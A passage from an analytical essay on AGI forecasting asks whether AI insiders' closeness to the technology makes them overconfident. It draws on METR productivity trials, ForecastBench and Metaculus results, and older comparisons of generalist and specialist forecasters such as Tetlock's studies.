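Kahneman and Klein recommend the "premortem", which could help researchers share what they know. Members of a team imagine that their plan has failed and spend two minutes writing down why. People forecasting AGI could imagine that it arrived in 2028, or that it still has not arrived in 2060, and write down why. A machine-learning researcher might think of causes that a generalist would miss, such as a training method that stops improving with scale, even if neither has a reliable intuition about the date.

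## Whether closeness to the technology breeds overconfidence

AI researchers have to guess the parts of a forecasting model that nobody has measured, and superforecasters' defenders say that people close to AI tend to guess in favour of early dates. They often call this hype, but the word covers several processes that would leave different evidence. People who expect AGI soon may choose the field, researchers' jobs may reward bold claims, researchers may plan as if nothing will go wrong, or they may adopt one another's mistakes. Some of these would make forecasts too early, and others would make them too certain.

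### Who goes into the field

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it than people who don't. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 machine-learning graduates expect AGI within ten years. If the companies trying to build it hire half of those 100 and 5% of the other 900, they will have 50 new staff who expect AGI within ten years and 45 who don't. More than half of the new staff will expect AGI soon, compared with a tenth of all graduates, before any of them has learned anything on the job.

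If this is what happens, insiders should have held their views before they joined, and researchers elsewhere shouldn't share them. Researchers who publish at AI conferences, surveyed by AI Impacts, do expect human-level AI much later than most company leaders do. The evidence about when insiders formed their views is mostly anecdotal. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote on a personal blog at the end of 2011 that he was keeping an earlier forecast, which gave an average date of 2028 for human-level AI. That was before AlexNet and ChatGPT, so the forecast cannot have been a reaction to either.

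Choosing a field because of a belief doesn't make the belief wrong. But agreement among 1,000 employees who already shared a belief about AGI when they applied is much weaker evidence for it than agreement among 1,000 people who started out undecided.

### What bold claims earn

Chief executives who are raising money benefit from forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon, and so do employees who own shares. If this distorts their forecasts, insiders should predict earlier dates in public than in private, and leaders should predict earlier dates than engineers. In LEAP, where predicting an early date brings no funding, industry staff gave much the same forecasts as economists, though only 20 of the industry staff worked at the leading companies.

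AI company leaders have been bolder in public. Todd concludes that their recent forecasts were mostly the only ones that were too optimistic, and only slightly so. Incentives could explain this, but leaders also see new models before the public does and may sincerely expect more progress. Checking whether their predicted dates get earlier just before a funding round would better test whether incentives are responsible.

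Incentives favor confident forecasts as well as early ones. A founder who told investors that AGI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 might be well calibrated but struggle to raise money.

### The planning fallacy

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's habit of underestimating how long their own plans will take, even when they know that similar plans have overrun. Kahneman had made this mistake himself as part of a team writing a school course on decision-making. The team members all expected to finish in one and a half to two and a half years, but the course took eight. After they had given their estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum specialist how similar teams had done. The specialist recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, yet had still given an estimate like everyone else's.

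The psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured the effect in 1994. Psychology students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. When asked how long they would need if everything went as badly as it could, they answered 49 days on average. Their expected times were optimistic, but the error in their worst-case estimates is closer to overconfidence, because even those were too short on average.

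In another of their experiments, people underestimated how long a task would take them, while observers overestimated how long it would take others. This might explain some of the disagreement about AI. A company leader who predicts what AI will do next year is partly describing the company's own plans. Superforecasters are observers, and so are most academics when the question is what OpenAI will release. We would then expect the leaders' predictions to be too early and the others' too late, which is roughly what Todd found. But finishing homework is very different from developing AGI, and observers may have predicted AI progress too late for other reasons, such as relying on outdated figures.

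### Shared information and shared errors

Colleagues read the same papers and hear the same rumours, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. With 100 colleagues and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. A researcher who hears the same date from 100 colleagues may feel very sure of it when the evidence is worth only two opinions.

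Shared errors make a group too sure of whatever it believes, but they don't necessarily make its forecasts too early. AI experts as a whole don't seem to agree closely enough for this to be a serious problem. LEAP's experts gave very different chances of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, and during the XPT, forecasts about AGI moved further apart among the few AI experts but closer together among superforecasters. People at a single AI company may agree more closely, but neither project had enough of them to check.

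The large error AI researchers have shared recently was to underestimate AI progress, whereas their critics expect them to overestimate it. Their median forecast for when AI would solve such a problem was decades too late.

### Famous predictions and their deadlines

The best-known evidence against insiders is a handful of public predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes four of the five below.

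| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a person can | 1985 | Missed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural-network pioneer, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021 | Radiologists remained in demand |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Missed |
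| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Programmers adopted agents; wider effects unclear |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed for software in general; true of Anthropic's code by September 2026 |

In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about 40. Simon had helped write some of the first AI programs, so he didn't lack technical knowledge.

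Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better than doctors and that hospitals would need fewer doctors as a result. AI Forecast Ledger grades the second claim. The number of radiologists in the US rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and knowing how neural networks learn did not help him predict how hospitals would divide up that work. Hinton had called the outcome "completely obvious", which makes this a clearer case of overconfidence than most.

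Musk's prediction failed by any ordinary reading. In April 2026, months after the deadline, the best AI system could complete software tasks with 80% reliability only if they took a person about three hours or less, according to METR data that Todd cites. Altman's prediction is harder to score because he said only that something "may" happen. METR (2026) notes that open-source programmers increasingly used agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025, so the first half of his prediction came true in at least one occupation.

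Whether Amodei was wrong depends on whose code he meant. METR estimated in February 2026 that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of the changes submitted to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. That figure leaves out other AI tools and code copied from chatbots, but AI was clearly still far from writing 90% of the world's code. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of its own code contributions in September. Amodei had said a year earlier that this was already true inside Anthropic. If he meant only Anthropic's code, his prediction came true between seven and 18 months after he made it, instead of within six.

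AI Forecast Ledger counted only one success among the five predictions it had settled by September 2026. It credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of AI companies, with predicting that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. But in his bet with the researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky had only put the chance at 16% or more, so this was a successful bet rather than a confident forecast. The site also selects the most attention-seeking predictions and uses AI models to check some of its grades, so we can't infer from its 20% success rate how accurate insiders usually are.

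A fairer sample would include forgotten predictions. In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, over a third of which put it 15 to 25 years away. They could not tell the experts' dates apart from the non-experts'. If working in AI made people expect human-level AI sooner, the experts' dates should have been earlier.

### How late the leaders were

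Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever AI company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, so by this rule they were too optimistic. But they were closer than researchers who expected a breakthrough in mathematics to take 30 years. The rule comes from 18 months in which AI progress sped up, and it might be too generous to the leaders in a slower period.

It also leaves open how to adjust longer predictions, such as a leader's date for AGI. If leaders are up to a year late whatever the deadline, something they expect in two years will take at most three. If things take up to three times as long as leaders say, it could take six. The students' theses took about 1.6 times as long as predicted, and Simon's chess champion took four times as long. We can't determine from six-month predictions alone which correction is right.

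We can't learn much about overconfidence from company leaders' public predictions. A leader who says that something will "probably" happen may mean 55% or 95%, and even a well-calibrated person would miss about 45% of the deadlines they gave a 55% chance of meeting. To check leaders' calibration, we would need dozens of predictions with stated probabilities, which they rarely give.

### The developers who thought AI was helping

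Readers can't tell whether public predictions reflect what insiders believe or what they want investors to hear. A trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025 avoids this problem because the participants had no AI product to sell.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports on 16 programmers who completed 246 tasks on large projects they already worked on. For each task, they first described the work and forecast how long it would take. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI. The forecasts implied that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it, but it actually took 119 minutes.

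The developers didn't notice and still believed after the trial that AI had cut their time by 20%, a finding the programmer Simon Willison highlights from the paper. A general tendency to underestimate how long work takes can't explain this, because it would have affected tasks with and without AI alike.

METR also asked outside specialists for forecasts. Machine-learning experts expected AI to cut the time by 38%, and economists expected 39%. All three groups were too optimistic, but the developers were the least optimistic, and the machine-learning experts' knowledge of AI gave them no visible advantage over the economists. The developers knew how much of their work depended on unwritten facts about old code, which an AI could not easily look up. Willison suspects that AI tools take much longer to learn to use well than people expect. If so, many of the developers were still learning to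 use them during the trial.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with better tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The ten returning developers now worked about 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 newcomers were about 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower.

These figures are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take a person 20. Others ran several agents at once, so nobody could say exactly how long each task had taken. METR now considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it concludes in a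 progress report (METR, 2026) that newer models speed developers up materially.

The revision changes what the first trial shows about optimism. The original developers had expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and within about a year the ten who returned were saving roughly 18%, with 24% well inside the estimate's range. Their expectation was wrong for the tools they had at first, but only about a year early, like the forecasts of the company leaders in Todd's rule.

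People still seem to overrate what AI does for them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

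METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it. Buehler and colleagues similarly found that people's estimates stopped being too optimistic when they had to connect them to how long past tasks had taken. If so, insiders might correct much of their optimism by keeping a record of their own predictions. The survey can't confirm this, because METR's staff may also do work that AI helps with less.

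### When forecasters expected AI to match them

Superforecasters are outsiders to machine learning, but they know forecasting well. If knowing a skill well makes people underrate AI at it, superforecasters should have been slow to expect AI to match them at forecasting.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead, but the trend pointed to AI catching up in late 2026. They contrasted the US election forecaster Nate Silver's guess that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters with the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one to two years.

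In the LEAP survey, the median forecast for when AI would beat the superforecasters' score was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Unlike Silver, the people closest to forecasting expected AI to win soonest. Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for eight-hour software tasks in a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, so they may simply have been more optimistic about AI benchmarks than the rest of the panel.

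Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that many superforecasters expected AI to win early because they thought the benchmark was flawed. The benchmark draws many questions from weather, sport and finance, where AI can process more data than a person can. New AI systems also enter every two weeks, so one will eventually get lucky. A superforecaster could therefore give 2028 for the benchmark and a much later date for AI matching a team of humans at forecasting a war or an election.

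### What the 2026 results show

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, where the superforecasters had still been well ahead in February.

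The LEAP question was about beating superforecasters, not being indistinguishable from them, so their median of 2028 has not strictly failed yet. But it already looks too late, and Silver's guess looks much worse. The simple trend line came closest, as it did on many of the XPT's questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has caught up. The human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, though discussion and updating are normally a large part of their work. The institute concedes that comparing new AI forecasts with old human ones grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

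Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and GPT-4.5's answers correlated with that price at 0.994. Copying the price is a reasonable way to score well, but it adds no information. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, checked every entrant with enough results in August and found none that had demonstrably beaten the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but on this evidence the superforecasters had not shown that they could add anything to the price either.

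Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* comparison on US interest-rate decisions as a better test. In it, an AI system only matched the market, while superforecasters had been 100% sure of a cut in September 2025, when the market put the chance at a little over 90%. The superforecasters were right, but this is weak evidence of superior skill. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.013, and the Good Judgment Project's volunteers had been right 84% of the time when they were certain.

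Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids the problem of old forecasts. Ten of its professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots, at the same time, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. The table gives the score of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

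| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The humans won every season, but the last two results are too close to distinguish from a tie. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The best individual humans still have a small edge. In summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in spring. The professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and all the questions resolve within months, so neither test shows who would be better at forecasting AGI.

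Until the middle of 2025, the bots seemed to be falling further behind, so anyone following these scores had no reason to expect AI to catch up soon. They could have doubted AI for that reason alone, without any professional pride.

### Whether specialists underrate AI at their own craft

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), he thought they were close. He still believes his earlier claim was probably true at the time, but he had overrated the role of judgment in forecasting. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, so it has less need for that shortcut. De Neufville now works with Preseen, a company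 that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in this conclusion, just as Good Judgment has an interest in the opposite one.

Specialists in any field could make his mistake. They know which parts of their work are hard for people and assume the same parts will be hard for AI. Some mathematicians on the LEAP panel made this argument about creativity. In METR's first trial, the developers expected less from AI than the outside experts did, and their caution was justified. But the superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to beat their benchmark sooner than anyone else on the panel did, so specialists don't always underrate AI at their own work.

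AI has remained unusually difficult to forecast, even for AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in early summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one a few months later. The AI forecasters made the same mistake as the humans even though they could search the machine-learning literature far faster than any superforecaster.

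## Generalists and specialists in other fields

Researchers have scored forecasts about AI for only a few years, so superforecasters' defenders often cite older comparisons in which generalists supposedly beat specialists. These comparisons are fewer than their reputation suggests, and specialists won some of them.

### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock began the best-known comparison in the 1980s and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They forecast events in various countries, mostly one to five years ahead. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a government would spend more on defence, less, or about the same. Each expert answered some questions in their specialism and others outside it, so the same people served as both specialists and well-read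 outsiders.

The specialists hardly did better than the outsiders. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) add that the experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies when forecasting leadership changes, policy changes and economic indicators.

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives the popular summary that the specialists were "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps". The chimp stands for someone who gives every answer the same probability. Tetlock and colleagues complain that some reviewers of the book went further and exaggerated how badly the experts had done. It did not show that experts were no better than the chimp, and it had no data on forecasts more than five years ahead.

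The outsiders were also professionals. Tetlock tested Berkeley undergraduates too, who had only short factual briefings, and they did clearly worse. Some knowledge of politics therefore helped a lot, while specialising in the country or subject added little. LEAP's AI forecasts follow a similar pattern. The public expected less progress than the experts did, but computer scientists and economists mostly agreed with each other.

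How experts used their knowledge affected their accuracy more than how much they knew. Tetlock divided them into "foxes" and "hedgehogs", terms made famous by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. In a questionnaire about their thinking, hedgehogs preferred to explain events with a single theory, while foxes drew on several and admitted exceptions. Foxes forecast better, and they were a little more accurate within their own specialism than outside it. Hedgehogs did worse on long-range questions within their specialism than outside it. Tetlock thought they used their extra knowledge to defend their theory.

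An AI researcher who thinks scaling explains everything is a hedgehog in this sense, and so is a superforecaster who treats every new technology as hype. The Good Judgment Project probably filtered out many hedgehogs by selecting for forecasting accuracy, which AI companies don't do when they hire. But nobody has measured how common hedgehogs are in either group.

### The claim about intelligence analysts

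The often-repeated claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% comes from a column that David Ignatius published in the *Washington Post* in November 2013. Citing a participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret material. The column did not give the underlying data.

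Later writers have often cited a paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues instead. That paper covers forecasts from August 2013 to May 2014, so most of its data did not exist when Ignatius wrote. It compares the Good Judgment Project with an internal prediction market in which analysts bet on events. The market's average Brier score was 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, which is better by

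(0.23 − 0.15) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 35%

Leech and Yagudin (2022) argue in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* that this figure mixes the effect of better forecasters with the effect of a better way of combining their forecasts. The project's best method was an algorithm that pooled the answers of thousands of ordinary volunteers with those of a few dozen superforecasters, while the analysts' forecasts were market prices. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a plain average of the project's forecasters did worse.

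The method used to combine forecasts can improve accuracy even when nobody learns anything new. Suppose several people each give an event a 70% chance, partly for different reasons. Each lacks some of the others' evidence, so the group should be surer than any one member. An algorithm can allow for this by, say, squaring the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%. If such events happen 85% of the time, the average Brier score improves by 15%, from 0.300 to 0.255.

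It is also doubtful that the analysts represent specialists, because they chose which questions to bet on. Someone who studied the Horn of Africa might have bet on the price of the rouble. Few people have the security clearance to trade in such a market, and prices are less reliable with few traders. The comparison suggests that secret information gave the analysts no decisive advantage, but it can't show that superforecasters forecast better than specialists.

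Leech and Yagudin looked for other comparisons and found surprisingly few. In some, the experts had aims besides accuracy. Others had too few experts to produce a good group forecast, as did the XPT. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, then by the formula for correlated errors, a group of 30 superforecasters is equivalent to about 3.1 independent forecasters and a group of five AI experts to about 2.3. The larger group would have a small advantage even if its members were individually no better.

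### Epidemics

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, specialists made better forecasts than the public. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople to predict four numbers about the pandemic for the end of the year. For each, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true number. The experts were more accurate and better calibrated, even compared with only the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test. This suggests that the experts' advantage came from knowing about epidemics and not just from being good with numbers.

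The experts still did badly. On average, only 1.8 of the four outcomes fell within their ranges, compared with the three expected of well-calibrated people, and they greatly underestimated the pandemic. Similarly, the XPT's AI experts predicted benchmark scores more accurately than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were still much too low.

A few weeks before Recchia's laypeople made their forecasts, superforecasters had made a good one. On 17 March 2020, Good Judgment's forecasters expected about 2.5 million COVID-19 deaths worldwide by the end of March 2021, according to The Penn Gazette's *getting it righter*. The official count was 2,818,245. About 7,500 people had died by the time of the forecast, so the forecasters had correctly foreseen growth of more than 300-fold. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that superforecasters can't imagine exponential growth, although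 it is a single success, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in publicising it.

In a larger test, Tara Kirk Sell and colleagues ran a tournament in which 562 volunteers spent 15 months answering 61 questions about outbreaks of 19 diseases. An unpublished extension of the study compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of health professionals on the same questions. Leech and Yagudin report that the forecasters were about 3% more accurate, which is close to a tie. They found no other study that compared one crowd with another.

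Even within one epidemic, the value of technical knowledge depends on the question. Nikos Bosse and colleagues asked a small group of people to forecast COVID-19 in Germany and Poland over the winter of 2020–21, and compared their answers with the combined forecast of many epidemiological models. The people's two-week forecasts scored about 11% better than the combined forecast on cases and 26% worse on deaths. Cases depend on people's behavior and government restrictions, which forecasters can follow in the news. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, so a model can calculate them from earlier case counts.

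### Clinical trials and laboratory results

Medical researchers have been poor at predicting the results of their own work. A team that included Daniel Benjamin and Jonathan Kimmelman surveyed 740 scientists who had recently registered clinical trials they were leading. Each gave the probability that the treatment would meet the trial's main goal, that the trial would recruit enough patients, and that it would finish on time.

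| Forecast by the trial's leader | Brier score (0.5 = always saying 50%) |
|---|---|
| Treatment meets the main goal | 0.50 |
| Trial recruits enough patients | 0.76 |
| Trial finishes on time | 1.04 |

The trial leaders' forecasts of whether the treatment would work were no better than answering 50% every time. Their forecasts about finishing on time were as bad as being certain of success every time and wrong in 52% of cases. All three kinds of forecast were too optimistic on average. The leaders knew more about their trials than anyone else did, but they still fell for the planning fallacy. The study had no generalists to compare them with, but it is a reason to distrust what AI company leaders say about their own schedules.

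In an earlier study, Benjamin, Kimmelman and a colleague asked cancer researchers whether other laboratories could reproduce published experiments. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a replication would find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five replications with results by then found one. More frequently cited researchers were more accurate, while those with more experience of the specific topic were less accurate. Five experiments are too few to prove that topic knowledge makes forecasts worse, but the result is some evidence against assuming that the closest specialist is the best forecaster.

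### Experiments and trends in social science

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested who could predict the results of an experiment on motivation. Nearly 10,000 online workers had alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, with different kinds of payment and encouragement. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academics the results for three versions of the task and asked them to predict the average number of presses in 15 others. They asked students and online workers the same questions.

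The academics' numbers were closer to the truth than the non-experts', but the non-experts were as good at ranking the versions from most to least effective. Among the academics, seniority, citations and field made no difference to accuracy. The average of all the academics' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics.

DellaVigna and Pope also found that a group of non-experts, selected because they had done well on some of the forecasts, matched or beat the academics on the others. This exposes a weakness in most comparisons between superforecasters and experts. The Good Judgment Project took the top 2% of its volunteers, while researchers usually recruit experts for their credentials, without checking how well they forecast. If superforecasters win, that may show only that selecting people for accuracy works. A fair test would also select the most accurate 2% of the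 specialists.

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested social scientists on trends such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. The scientists saw past data and then forecast each month of the following year. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or the combined forecast of 802 members of the public.

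But the Forecasting Collaborative found that social scientists were more accurate if they had expertise in the particular trend, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and based their forecasts on past data. This fits Tetlock's finding that foxes gained from expertise because they did not rely on one theory. The best specialists used both their knowledge of the subject and simple trend lines, so forecasters don't always have to choose between the two.

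### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Most of these comparisons cover a few months or years, but an AGI forecast may cover decades. Tetlock asked a few longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 he and his colleagues could score them. Experts estimated the chance that each country on a list would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes in national borders.

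Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance. They defined specialists as people with postgraduate education in a relevant discipline who saw the topic as central to their professional identity. The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

The researchers measured accuracy with a statistic called AUC. For the nuclear forecasts, this is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired nuclear weapons than to a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89 on the 25-year nuclear forecasts, which means specialists ranked about 3% of pairs wrongly and generalists about 11%. On borders, the score was only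 0.86 even for five-year forecasts, the easiest task.

The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons grew as they forecast further ahead, even though chance events accumulate over 25 years and might be expected to make everyone's knowledge less useful. Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy fell faster over time for forecasts about borders, where expertise had given no advantage even in the short run.

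A plausible explanation is that building a bomb takes preparations that a specialist can recognise. A country needs enriched uranium or plutonium and engineers, which take time to acquire, and it usually has an enemy. A specialist in 1997 knew which countries met these conditions. Nobody has a similar list of conditions for border changes, which can follow the sudden collapse of a government.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses, including small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and little time for the forecasters to think. The specialists' lead depended partly on luck. It would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Still, the researchers scored every forecast in the sets they used, and the commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard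 sometimes* praises them for this, since it is easy to pick out one especially good or bad prediction from the past.

### A million forecasts by crowds

In October 2026 the journal PNAS published a much larger test of forecasting. The psychologist Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subject areas and ten years. Overall, the crowds were well calibrated. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that they were already well calibrated when information was scarce.

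The exceptions are more relevant to AI. The crowds overestimated the probability of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it for events involving elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report from Israel. Their error on technology was in the opposite direction from that of the superforecasters who underestimated AI benchmark scores.

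The two findings are compatible. Technology is a much wider category than AI, and questions on these sites often ask whether something will happen by a fixed date. A crowd can overestimate the chance that a company will release its next model on time and underestimate what the model will be able to do. The participants weren't superforecasters, and Gilead and colleagues didn't compare specialists with generalists. Their result is evidence against the idea that people without inside knowledge always expect technology to develop too slowly, but we can learn little from it about AGI.

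Forecasts can also look well calibrated overall because errors on different subjects cancel out. Suppose technology events with a 70% forecast happened 60% of the time and election events with the same forecast happened 80% of the time. With equal numbers of each, the forecasts would look perfectly calibrated. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration depended on the subject, the time left before the event and the size of the trade. So a forecaster's good record across many subjects may be weak evidence of how well they forecast one of them.

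Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, welcomed the PNAS result but found it unsurprising. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, calls calibration "kind of a dumb standard" because a market can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Decker therefore compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts. The markets consistently beat all of them except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. They even beat ViEWS, Uppsala University's specialised model for forecasting deaths in armed conflict, so in geopolitics at least, a crowd willing to bet can outdo such a model.

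### When specialists have an advantage

A specialist's most useful advantage is causal knowledge that outsiders cannot easily look up. Nuclear specialists had it in 1997, and epidemiologists had it in April 2020. Tetlock's political experts had less of it, because an outsider who read a good newspaper knew most of what mattered. The intelligence analysts had many secret facts, but these differ from causal knowledge, since a secret about one meeting may reveal little about what a government will do next year.

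Past frequencies reduce this advantage. If leaders in some region have lost power in one year out of eight, anyone can start from 12.5%, and a specialist has to know something unusual to improve on it. Specialists can use these frequencies too, as the best social scientists did, but their other knowledge then adds less.

Kahneman and Klein stress that good intuition depends on quick feedback, and the lack of it helps explain why trial leaders forecast so badly. A trial may take years, and few scientists lead enough of them to learn from the results. But the nuclear specialists did well at 25-year forecasts, which nobody can practise. They could reason from what a weapons programme requires. Feedback is therefore less important when the causes are well understood.

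Longer horizons make almost every forecast harder, but they do not always favour generalists. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, specialists had a larger lead on nuclear weapons at 25 years than at five. If AI works the same way, critics can argue that the AI experts' lead on the XPT's benchmark questions should grow in longer forecasts. That would support their conclusion that superforecasters' AGI dates deserve a discount. However, the argument rests on one subject in one small study, and LEAP's experts had little or no lead over superforecasters.

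### Between geopolitics and chess

The forecaster Eli Lifland places forecasting questions on a spectrum from geopolitics to chess. Superforecasters have proved themselves in geopolitics, but anyone who wanted to predict the best chess move would ask a chess master instead. Many professional judgments fall in between. Grant-makers, for example, have to predict what each charity would do with a grant, and Lifland expects an experienced grant-maker to do this better than a superforecaster. He thinks a question's position on the spectrum depends mainly on how specialised and complex its subject is, and less on how far ahead the forecast is. He finds it very unclear where long-term AI forecasts belong.

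There is a good case that AI forecasting is closer to chess than to geopolitics in how much it depends on specialist knowledge. Most people grow up hearing about elections and wars, so even non-specialists have a passable idea of how politics works. Until recently, few people knew that much about AI. Geopolitical forecasters can also count past coups or treaties, while AGI has no obvious precedent. And some AI forecasts needed technical knowledge, such as Steinhardt's estimate of how far two published methods together could raise the best MMLU score.

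This comparison is flawed because chess masters have played thousands of games and learned the result of each within hours, while AI researchers have had no similar practice at forecasting AGI. They did no better than chance even on a much narrower question, when Wen and colleagues asked them which of two research ideas had worked better. If forecasting AI is as specialised a skill as chess, perhaps nobody has learned to do it well yet.

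One argument for placing AI closer to geopolitics is that a forecast of AGI has to cover economics and politics as well as machine learning. Developers need money, electricity and advanced chips, most of which are made in Taiwan. Governments may restrict exports or forbid some kinds of training. An engineer who trains language models has no special knowledge of most of this. And the superforecasters' largest error in the XPT was about spending.

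But even if forecasting AGI resembles forecasting geopolitics, superforecasters' record doesn't establish that they would be good at it. They earned their reputation on short-range questions that often had useful precedents. In Tetlock's study of borders, where political questions lacked these advantages, everyone's accuracy fell quickly as forecasts reached further ahead, and neither generalists nor specialists had an edge. If AGI is comparable, neither superforecasters nor AI researchers would deserve much trust about 2050.

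Nuclear proliferation may be a closer match to AGI than the fields at either extreme. Both a bomb and AGI require technical ingredients that accumulate over years, and then a decision to build. Specialists can track the compute available to AI developers much as they can track a country's enriched uranium. That favours the AI experts, but nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, whereas physicists know how much uranium a bomb needs.

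The nuclear specialists' task was also easier because AUC measures only whether they ranked countries in the right order. Someone who gave Pakistan 20%, North Korea 15% and every other country 5% would have correctly ranked those two above the rest, even if all the probabilities were far too low. An AI researcher may similarly know which abilities AI will acquire first and still be decades wrong about when it will have them all.

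## Forecasters with both a track record and knowledge of AI

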